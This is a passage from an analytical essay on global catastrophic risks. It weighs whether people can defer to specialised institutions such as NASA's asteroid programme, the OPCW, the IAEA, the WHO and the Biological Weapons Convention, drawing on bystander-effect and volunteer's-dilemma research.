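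It works only if people judge the chosen body correctly. Suppose a public agency becomes responsible for the stockpile audit, and the five foundations believe it has a 5% chance of failing to do the job. A second audit would cost a foundation $10 million for an expected benefit of at most $5 million, so they all leave the audit to the agency. If the agency's true chance of failure is 30%, there is a 30% chance of no audit, more than five times the figure before the agency had the job. Had the foundations known the true figure, some of them would have paid for an audit often enough in the new equilibrium to reduce that chance to 7.6%. The harm comes from their misplaced confidence, which an agency with an impressive mandate but little capacity is likely to produce.

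### Evidence from bystanders

Psychologists had studied a similar problem before Diekmann gave it a mathematical form. In 1964 Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account. The news reports led Darley and Latané to test whether people help less when they think others could help, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

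In one experiment, students sat alone in separate rooms and talked about college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned being prone to seizures, and later seemed to have one and begged for help. The students couldn't tell what anyone else was doing. By the end of the fit, 85% of those who believed they alone could hear it had gone to get help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. Many of those who did nothing had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right, so indifference doesn't explain their inaction well.

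Darley and Latané thought that being in a group dilutes both responsibility and potential blame. They also suggested that a bystander may assume help is on its way and that a second attempt would be redundant or even harmful, which is close to premise 4.

The result is less bleak for the victim. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single witness. Delay was a bigger problem. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim with one witness had about a 50% chance of receiving help within 45 seconds, while a victim with five had no chance. After the first minute, somebody was likely to help in every condition.

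In one variation, five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and they reported the seizure as readily as the rest. This is weak evidence that people don't defer to someone better qualified, because the group was so small and fetching help requires no medical training. People might well defer if the task were to treat the seizure.

Street cameras let researchers study real emergencies with larger crowds. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be Helped?*, examined 219 recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average almost four did. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1.

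The study by Philpot and colleagues undermines the popular belief that a victim surrounded by people will usually get no help. It doesn't refute the earlier experiment, because it did not measure whether each person was less likely to help in a crowd. A victim can be more likely to get help when more people are present, even if each of them is less likely to give it. The study also counted even a calming gesture as help, although its silent recordings would have missed people who only spoke.

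Experiments with money give similar results. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that cases with no volunteer became rarer, which contradicts it. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8. In a group of 103 with the lower cost, 21% volunteered, whereas the theory predicts fewer than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three with the lower cost had none. Only one group of about 100 played at each cost, so the result for the largest groups needs repeating.

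The likely explanation is that people differ in their willingness to help. In an experiment in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), a "victim" steadily lost money until somebody paid to stop the loss. Most people who were alone helped at once, while people in groups waited, apparently hoping that someone else would pay. About 30% never helped, so a lone witness may do nothing, but a larger group probably includes someone willing to help.

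Some people even prefer to do the job themselves. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to everyone in a group except one person, and let the others give up a small sum to help that person. Between 15% and 36% acted as "let-me-do-it" types, who volunteered at the first possible moment even when others could have done so. If 15% of people are like this, the chance that a random group of 20 contains none is about 4%, and in a group of 100 it is practically zero.

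These findings are reassuring about tasks that one willing person can finish, such as reporting a newly discovered asteroid, but much less so about most catastrophic risks. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that eager volunteers are enough to overcome free-riding unless the task needs widespread participation, as disease surveillance does because it needs a working laboratory in every country. The share of eager volunteers also fell when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, and a vaccine programme costs far more than that. People who rely on a specialised agency may also not discover that it has done nothing until the catastrophe happens, whereas a bystander at a street fight can see that nobody has stepped in.

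### The case for decentralisation

Stephen Davies objects to relying on central specialists even when they do act. In his book for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, he accepts that markets misprice catastrophic risks. But he expects central plans and global megaprojects to adapt badly to change, citing the British health service during COVID-19. According to the institute, he wants governments, markets, families and individuals to share responsibility for preparing, so that many people can experiment and gradually improve their methods.

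Davies draws on Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that ordinary people often solve collective problems that in theory they can't. Christopher Coyne uses her work in a similar way in an Independent Institute review of a book by Andrew Leigh. Ostrom argued that problems such as climate change need *polycentric* solutions, with many centres of decision, because conditions differ so much from place to place.

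Several independent attempts can have a better chance of success than one stronger attempt. Suppose a central team has a 60% chance of producing a vaccine in time, while each of ten smaller teams has a 20% chance. If the smaller teams try different approaches, so that their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. On this view, outsiders add value because they work differently from the specialists, and premise 4 is false.

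The same arithmetic counts against decentralisation when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. If one laboratory working with a dangerous virus has a 1% chance of a leak, ten such laboratories have a 9.6% chance of at least one. Free experimentation produces more vaccines but also creates more places where something can go wrong. In an article quoted in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Preparing for another Covid-style catastrophe requires a fresh approach* (2024), Davies rejects controls on innovation, arguing that they would cut off the best source of solutions. This is a strong argument against controls on vaccine development but a weak one against controls on the technology for making new pathogens.

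He also warns that a global government could become a permanent tyranny run by "ignorant and fallible elites", which would itself be a catastrophe. This seems a fair objection to world government, but it has little force against a treaty body with a few hundred inspectors, let alone the three-person unit for biological weapons, because neither could become a tyranny.

Coyne's objection is more damaging to the deferral argument, because it concerns the incentives of the actors with the most authority. Governments built the nuclear weapons they now promise to control, and a large arsenal that makes one government feel safer may make its rivals feel less safe. Coyne cites the historian Lawrence Wittner, who credits the worldwide disarmament movement with helping to keep governments from using nuclear weapons after 1945. The movement's influence is hard to separate from the fear of retaliation.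 If Wittner is right, though, millions of people with no mandate helped reduce a risk they could have left to generals and diplomats. They did so by pressuring governments, which still made the decisions.

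## Risks that have a specialised institution

Asteroids, chemical weapons, nuclear material and pandemics each have at least one institution whose main task is to deal with them. Most have operated for decades, so we can check whether they do what they must for the deferral argument to hold.

### The Rhodes and Kemp mapping

Rhodes and Kemp's list of such bodies is still the most complete. They covered eight hazards, counting pandemics and biological and chemical weapons as one. They added two "drivers", ecological collapse and inequality, which they think make societies more vulnerable to any hazard. They took these from a list of factors in the collapse of earlier civilisations. For each hazard and driver, they mapped the treaties, agencies, expert networks and campaign groups that deal with it, and recorded what these cover, what they miss and what needs attention.

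The clusters differ widely in size. Environmental law includes about 1,300 agreements between three or more countries, while inequality has little beyond a non-binding development goal. The larger clusters don't reliably work better. Rhodes and Kemp judge that the ozone treaties are effective, but that the biodiversity treaties have failed to stop the damage despite covering their subject well. Even good coverage tends to leave out the worst cases. The climate treaties are designed around average warming and have no procedure for a sudden tipping point, and the UN's disaster office concentrates on natural disasters well below the catastrophic scale.

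These ratings are informed judgements. Rhodes and Kemp give no scoring rule that another researcher could use to reproduce them, and they could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings. They also finished their survey before COVID-19. It is a good guide to which institutions exist, but judging how well each one performs requires examining its record more closely.

### Asteroids

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) describes two international groups that coordinate work on asteroids, both under the UN committee on outer space. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories with the centres that calculate orbits. It warns governments about any object wider than 10 metres that has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which had 20 members in October 2025, begins to assess ways of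 deflecting an object if it is wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. Both groups depend on their members for telescopes and spacecraft, and the planning group can only advise.

NASA, the American space agency, is responsible for much of the search. In 1998 the US Congress told it to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. NASA did so, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The Global Challenges Foundation now puts the share at more than 96%, or 878 asteroids, which implies that fewer than 40 have yet to be found. Asteroids this large could alter the global climate. In Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*, NASA's head of science, Nicola Fox, says that no known object large enough to worry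 about has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years.

The search for smaller asteroids has gone much less well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Dreier (2019) explains in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that Congress provided no specific funding for this, and that NASA had found only 40% by January 2019. The space journalist Leonard David puts the figure at 44% five years after the deadline. At the pace implied by those two figures, NASA would need about seventy more years to reach 90%. Astronomers know of more than 11,000 asteroids of this size, so if 44% is right, about 14,000 remain undiscovered. The Global Challenges Foundation estimates that an asteroid between 140 metres and a kilometre wide could devastate a region or a continent and kill millions. Rhodes and Kemp think such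 an impact could also indirectly cause a global catastrophe.

Progress was slow partly because smaller asteroids are fainter and far more numerous, but a lack of money clearly mattered too, because NASA's budget for this work later grew more than fortyfold in ten years. NASA's own plans for human spaceflight, which overlapped with the study of asteroids, seem to have contributed more to this growth than laws or public alarm did. In 2013, an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Even this apparently had little effect on the budget.

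Most of NASA's planetary defence budget now pays for NEO Surveyor, a $1.2 billion infrared space telescope being built to find the 140-metre objects not yet found. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planned spending on planetary defence rising from $304 million a year to $346 million, then falling to $81 million as the telescope's costs drop. Spending on the rest of the American programme stays at roughly $40 million a year, less than half the cost of the inspectorate for chemical weapons.

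The asteroid warning system had its first real test in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile searching for NASA reported 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide. Observatories around the world followed it, and three centres calculated the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. On 29 January, when the chance stood at 1.3%, the UN's space office formally notified all member states. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. By 24 February, further observations had reduced it to 0.004%, and the network told governments that the asteroid posed no significant risk over the next century.

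The rise before the fall was not a mistake. Early observations leave a wide band of possible paths. As the band narrows, the Earth may take up a growing share of it, until a further observation moves the band off the Earth entirely. The network published its changing estimates, and different centres checked them. However, The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* reports Fox's evidence to Congress that NASA had to explain what was going on to officials from other American agencies, who had only just taken up their posts under a new president.

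The alert tested the exchange of information but not the decision to act. The planning group judged it too early to design a mission. After early April the asteroid would be too faint to observe until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% when it faded from view, governments would have had to choose between starting to build a spacecraft they would probably never need and waiting until 2028, which would leave only about four years before a possible impact. The asteroid was later estimated to be about 60 metres wide, and one of that size could cause severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. No government had committed in advance to paying for a mission.

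In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. This is strong evidence that a collision can deflect an asteroid. But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres wide. An asteroid a kilometre wide with the same density would have about 240 times the mass, so the same collision would change its speed far less. Deflecting it would take a much larger effort or many more years of warning.

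**Dependence on one country.** NASA funded the search that found 2024 YR4, and the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, is at an American observatory. European centres can calculate orbits independently, but they need those observations. For the 2027 budget year, the White House asked Congress to cut NASA by 23%. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) gives a cut of 26.2% for planetary science, the division that funds planetary defence, but doesn't specify the effect on asteroid work. Congress had rejected similar cuts in January (Koeppel, 2026, *What is the skinny budget and what does it mean for NASA?*). Koeppel and Dreier both work for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

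NEO Surveyor has had strong support so far, but its schedule has never been entirely safe. An earlier White House proposed delaying the mission by two years. In May 2026 a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule, according to AGU (2026), the American association of earth and space scientists, but this is not yet law. NASA (2026) reported in October that development was continuing, and the agency has committed to launching by June 2028.

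Asteroids come closest to fitting the argument for deferring to specialised institutions. A specialised body exists, can find them, and searched for the most dangerous ones first. An outside group with a few million dollars would add little to that search, but it could do more by campaigning for NASA's budget or working out how to feed people after an impact.

### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a legal right to inspect, which the asteroid groups don't need. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using these weapons. Members must declare any stocks they hold and destroy them while inspectors watch. They must also open civilian chemical plants to inspection, because many nerve agent ingredients have peaceful uses.

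The OPCW has succeeded almost completely in overseeing the destruction of declared chemical weapons. In July 2023, the United States destroyed its remaining stocks, which were the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. This was more than a decade later than the convention had planned, but few disarmament treaties have eliminated a whole class of declared weapons with inspectors confirming it. The task suited inspection well because inspectors can weigh an agent such as mustard gas before it is incinerated.

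It also helped that the main owners of chemical weapons wanted to get rid of them. The United States and Russia held most of the tonnage, and by the 1990s both regarded it as old, dangerous to store and of little military value. The OPCW gave each country confidence that the other was destroying its share. This was valuable, but easier than disarming a government that wants to keep its weapons.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors oversaw the removal or destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, a considerable achievement during a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything. Further attacks followed, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible for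 several of them, including sarin attacks in 2017.

The OPCW suspected for years that the Syrian declaration was incomplete, but it could not force the government to correct it. Only the UN Security Council could impose serious penalties, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto them. In 2017 Russia also blocked the renewal of the OPCW's joint investigation with the UN. The OPCW's members then voted to let it name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step stopped the government from hiding weapons. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

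The convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state at short notice. On paper this is one of the strongest powers in any arms control treaty, but no member has ever used it. A country that demands an inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return.

The OPCW's budget is small but steady, at €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027, with about 40% going to verification (OPCW, 2025). The 2026 figure is about 18% higher than the roughly €70 million that Rhodes and Kemp gave in 2019, but prices in the euro area rose by more than that over the same period. Members' compulsory contributions fund almost all of the budget.

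In the budget decision, the members called on 32 member states to pay the contributions they owe, and warned that late payments affect the OPCW's operations. Money that arrives after the end of a year is too late for that year's work. For 2026 the members redirected €1.75 million of such leftover funds to cybersecurity and the protection of buildings, partly because demonstrators forced their way into the headquarters in 2021. They gave €438,498, a quarter as much, to a new fund for the mission in Syria. The mission is to rely mainly on voluntary donations, even though it deals with the most serious known breach of the convention.

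The budget also provides for 210 inspections of industrial sites in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so at the 2026 rate a site would be inspected about once every 24 years on average. Inspectors visit the riskiest plants much more often, but for most ordinary plants the OPCW relies on national authorities and the deterrent effect of a possible visit.

The premises of the deferral argument hold quite well for declared stocks of chemical weapons. The OPCW has the skill to investigate hidden stocks but lacks access, and outsiders have been useful there. Syrian medical and rescue workers collected samples and testimony that inspectors could not collect themselves, and independent investigators analysed videos of the attacks. Although chemical weapons have one of the strongest inspectorates, they are probably among the hazards least likely to cause a global catastrophe.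 They can kill thousands of people, but they aren't contagious, so it is hard to see how an attack could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Nuclear weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much larger inspectorate, with about 2,500 staff in total and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Inspectors check a country's accounts against what they can weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They use a measure called a significant quantity, roughly enough material to make a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

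This system works best on material a country has declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly on sites next to buildings the IAEA had regularly visited. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for undeclared work. Most countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

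Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s. The IAEA deserves some of the credit for the difference, but so do American promises to defend allies, the expense of a weapons programme and pressure from the great powers. Its inspectors can reassure a government that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which removes one reason to build its own. It is impossible to say precisely how much this contributed.

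Detecting a violation doesn't determine how states will respond. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the following day, the United States joined the attacks later that month, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Inspectors could no longer monitor a stock of highly enriched uranium that they had previously been able to measure. North Korea expelled inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

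The larger gap is in the IAEA's mandate. A nuclear war would begin with existing weapons, and the agency has no authority over those. It can't count warheads, inspect missile silos or take part in a decision to launch, so preventing nuclear war can't be left to it. The Global Challenges Foundation gives an estimate of 12,241 nuclear weapons worldwide, more than 90% of them in Russia and the United States.

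Treaties between the nuclear powers once did part of this work. New START limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty, which was the last binding limit on the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

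The remaining agreements mostly govern who may have nuclear weapons and whether they may test them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has not taken effect because several countries whose ratification is required have refused, though its monitoring network operates and can detect explosions. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Hotlines and agreements to give notice of missile launches also survive, and may matter more in a crisis than a limit on warheads would.

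Arms control has achieved more than its present condition suggests. The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen by more than 80% from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Rhodes and Kemp nevertheless doubt that the reductions went far enough to prevent a nuclear winter after an all-out war. Wilfred Wan, who writes on nuclear weapons for the Global Challenges Foundation, expects the total to start rising again. He is also concerned that cyberattacks and conventional strikes could damage nuclear forces during a war and provoke a nuclear response that neither side had planned. He cites Ukraine's drone attack in June 2025 on Russian bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. Separate forums discuss nuclear, space and cyber matters, with little contact between them.

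So the first premise of the deferral argument holds for nuclear material but not for nuclear war. The governments that control the weapons are well able to reduce the danger, but each has reasons to keep its arsenal. Independent scrutiny, which philanthropy has funded, is therefore still worth doing, however good the IAEA's inspectors are.

### Pandemics

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the main international body for infectious disease, though it is less narrowly specialised, since it also deals with cancer, tobacco and childbirth. It led the global campaign against smallpox, which was infecting at least 10 million people a year when the WHO intensified its efforts in 1967. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

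Smallpox could be eradicated partly because it infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, which helped health workers find cases and vaccinate the people around them. The vaccine was cheap, gave lasting protection and survived tropical heat. Both superpowers supported the campaign during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated large quantities of vaccine. The campaign's funding was modest, and its managers often had to ask for more.

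COVID-19 had none of the first three features at the start. People could spread it before they felt ill, it had probably come from an animal, and there was no vaccine for most of the first year. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, a fiftieth of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

Covid-19 was hard to contain, but the response was also slow. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel it commissioned concluded that it could have done so at least a week earlier. The panel was harsher about governments, many of which did little in February. A declaration brings no troops, money or compulsory measures. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks, but the WHO can't enter a country uninvited or punish one that conceals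 information. It needed China's consent to send experts, and it was polite in public about Chinese cooperation while some of its officials complained in private that data were arriving late.

The WHO's capacity also depends on what its members can do at home. It has over 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries, but it doesn't run national laboratories or hospitals. Rhodes and Kemp cite the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which found that no country was fully prepared, that most had set aside no money to fill the gaps they knew about, and that few had tested whether their plans worked. That warning was right, but the index's ranking was less useful because it measured capacity and could not measure whether leaders would use it. The United States ranked first, and more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19.

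In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to correct some of these failures. Under it, countries should strengthen prevention and surveillance and share vaccines more fairly. It explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The hardest question, how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them, is left to an annex that is still unfinished. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

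A country that discovers a new virus can help everyone by sending samples abroad, but companies elsewhere may use them to make vaccines that the country can't afford or obtain. Rhodes and Kemp recount that the international system for sharing influenza samples broke down over this dispute in 2006 and 2007. The WHO then created a framework that linked sample sharing to stocks of vaccines and treatments for poorer countries. The annex would extend a similar bargain to other pathogens. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Companies want legal certainty and protection for their patents, while many poorer countries want firm obligations after waiting for vaccines during COVID-19. The influenza framework is evidence that a compromise is possible, though it covers only one family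 of viruses.

The United States, long the largest funder of the World Health Organization (WHO), left it in January 2026. The WHO's core budget for all of its work in 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, down from the $5.3 billion it originally proposed. Members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, which should make its income more predictable, but it still planned to cut almost a quarter of its 9,400 staff by the middle of 2026. The WHO also loses information, because American laboratories and disease specialists had worked closely with its programmes. Some of that cooperation can continue informally, but no treaty requires it.

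A supporter of deferral could reply that the WHO is still best placed to coordinate a response, and that a rival body would only cause confusion. This is a persuasive reason to leave coordination to the WHO, but a poor reason to leave it laboratories, vaccine research or stockpiles, most of which it has never had the money or authority to provide. Premise 4 therefore fails for much of what would reduce the risk. Premise 3 is also doubtful, because a shrinking organisation responsible for every disease will struggle to protect spending on preparing for a pandemic worse than any it has seen.

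### What goes with success

It is more useful to compare a success and a failure of the same institution, since its staff, legal form and general reputation vary less. Comparisons between the four institutions are not very informative because they deal with such different hazards.

| Institution | Success | Failure or shortfall | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Finding asteroids over 1 km | Finding those over 140 m | Fainter, more numerous objects; no money attached to the task |
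| OPCW | Destroying declared stocks | Finding Syria's hidden weapons | No free access; a powerful ally protected the offender |
| IAEA | Checking declared material | Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | No right to search undeclared sites |
| WHO | Eradicating smallpox | Early response to COVID-19 | A harder disease; late information; no vaccine |

Every success involved a measurable task. Asteroids, tonnes of nerve agent, kilograms of plutonium and cases of smallpox can all be counted, so funders could see progress and staff knew when they had finished. But NASA's second search was just as measurable and fell far behind, so a clear target is not enough. The successes may also be due to the type of hazard rather than the institution. People usually understand a danger they can count, and they would probably have made some progress against it under almost any institution.

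Access has better support, since the lack of it contributed to three of the four shortfalls, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Governments open their sites most readily when they have little to hide, as the United States and Russia did with stocks they no longer wanted. Access may therefore be a sign that countries already agree, in which case giving an inspectorate stronger formal powers would help less than the table suggests. No country has used its right to request a challenge inspection, which is consistent with this explanation.

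The evidence that steady funding helps specialised institutions is weaker than one might expect. A lack of steady funding held back the search for smaller asteroids, but the smallpox campaign succeeded with uncertain funding, and the OPCW's reliable budget did not help it to disarm Syria. Funding probably matters most when nobody is resisting the work, because it is then the main limit on how much gets done.

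Institutions also tend to succeed when states have little conflict over the task itself, even if they disagree about other things. The Cold War did not prevent the eradication of smallpox, because neither side gained anything from the disease. Russia and the United States kept destroying chemical weapons while they quarrelled about much else. Their disagreements over Syria and their own nuclear arsenals, by contrast, were about what an inspector would have had to change.

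Four institutions are too few to separate the effects of four features that so often occur together. All four also survived long enough to have a record, so the sample leaves out bodies that governments abolished or never created. Their successes are completed tasks, and showing that these lowered the risk of catastrophe takes a further argument. That argument is strong for smallpox and large asteroids. It is weak for chemical weapons, which were unlikely ever to kill a tenth of humanity, and weaker still for nuclear war, where the institution that does the inspections has no authority over the weapons.

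## Risks that have no strong institution of their own

A treaty bans biological weapons, but no institution enforces it. No treaty or international agency covers supervolcanoes or mirror bacteria, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made. Nor does any cover the worldwide famine that could follow an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Until specialised institutions exist with the powers they need, national governments and volunteers have to handle these risks.

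### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. They must also prevent such work within their borders. The treaty has 189 members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference.

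The 1972 ban on biological weapons covers any germ or toxin that a country holds in a type or quantity with no peaceful justification. Because it does not rely on a list of forbidden organisms, it also applies to pathogens that nobody had imagined when it was written. But violations are hard to prove. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory may grow the same bacterium in the same kind of steel tank, so inspectors could not prove a violation by weighing what they found, as they can with mustard gas.

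A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members are also supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. The highest number of reports submitted in one year is 113, from about three-fifths of members, and no international body is responsible for checking them.

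The Soviet Union was one of the three countries entrusted with the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it began to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use in weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed roughly 65 to 100 people, according to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. For years the authorities blamed contaminated meat and denied any link to weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

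Inspectors might not have exposed the programme. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts offered innocent explanations, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. UN inspectors did better in Iraq, where they had much stronger powers after the Gulf War. They found that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons. So inspection can work in biology, but a great power could refuse the inspections that Iraq had to accept after losing the war.

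In the 1990s the BWC's members negotiated a protocol to create an inspectorate. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching a determined cheat. The Soviet case gives some support to the claim that a determined cheat would escape detection. But an inspectorate can be useful without catching every cheat. A government that expects regular inspections has to make any secret programme smaller and more expensive, and foreign intelligence agencies can learn where to look from a single inspection that raises suspicion.

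The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no organisation to implement it. Its members have only the Implementation Support Unit, which they created in 2006 to organise meetings, collect the yearly reports and help countries write the necessary laws. In 2022 they raised its staff from three to four. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern. Voluntary donations may pay for the extra posts.

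The convention, including its meetings, costs just over $2.1 million a year, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), a booklet from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. That is about $11,000 per member and roughly a fortieth of the chemical weapons inspectorate's budget. When the convention's budget was even smaller, Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

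The budget in Ord's comparison is small mainly because the mandate is small. Ten times as much money would pay for more workshops and legal advice, which would be worth having, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory. The support unit does need its present budget to be secure, and it hasn't always been. In April 2017, Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* reported that unpaid contributions had left enough money for staff contracts only until the end of that month. Russia, Britain and the United States had written jointly to the other members in March to ask them to pay.

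Voluntary contributions help fill the gap. UNODA reports that the European Union has given more than €14 million since 2006, mostly for training and similar work in developing countries. That averages about €700,000 a year over twenty years, which is large relative to a budget of $2.1 million. However, donors choose which projects to support and can stop giving.

Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can point out that few countries are now suspected of having biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiations by the analyst Richard Guthrie, acknowledges that the BWC lacks formal verification but gives it much of the credit for preventing these weapons from becoming widespread.

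The treaty probably deserves some credit for how rarely biological weapons have been used, but it is hard to say how much. Germs act slowly, are difficult to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops, so many generals may not have wanted them. The Soviet programme shows that the norm failed to restrain the state best able to break it. If technical difficulty was a major reason these weapons were rarely used, the past is a poor guide to a future in which biology is easier. The chair of the current negotiations has already cited reports of new viruses designed with AI. The treaty binds only governments, so national police and laboratory controls are the main defence against groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. The attack harmed nobody because the cult had used a harmless strain.

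### The negotiations to strengthen the treaty

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen it, including verification, which they had avoided since 2001. They gave the group 15 meeting days a year and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it missed that date. Its mandate ends after its last session, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists for 7–11 December 2026.

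By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, either formally or in informal talks. But all agreement is provisional until the members accept the whole document by consensus, so one country can block everything. Countries can also quickly withdraw informal agreement. On the first day of the August session, the chair tried to confirm passages that delegates had agreed in private, and several countries objected to wording they had apparently accepted a few weeks earlier.

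The remaining text covers some of the oldest disputes. Countries that import biological equipment want a way to challenge refused sales, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse any sale that might help a weapons programme. Members also disagree about whether future verification measures could be legally binding, whether bodies such as the EU may pay into a fund for poorer members, and how far the new arrangements should depend on consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. In August the United States also withheld agreement on several points, and CBW Events thought its position on outside donors might reflect a change of policy.

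The penultimate session did make progress. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), credits a move to smaller groups with producing compromises, especially on a new system of scientific advice. But five days is very little time for the remaining work. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he remained optimistic but warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

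Even complete success in December would not produce an inspectorate. The draft would create the scientific advisory system, a system for helping members with peaceful uses of biology, and another working group to discuss verification. A review conference in 2027 would have to act on the recommendations. The chair wants the conference to put some of them into effect immediately, because anything it postpones might have to wait until the next one in 2032.

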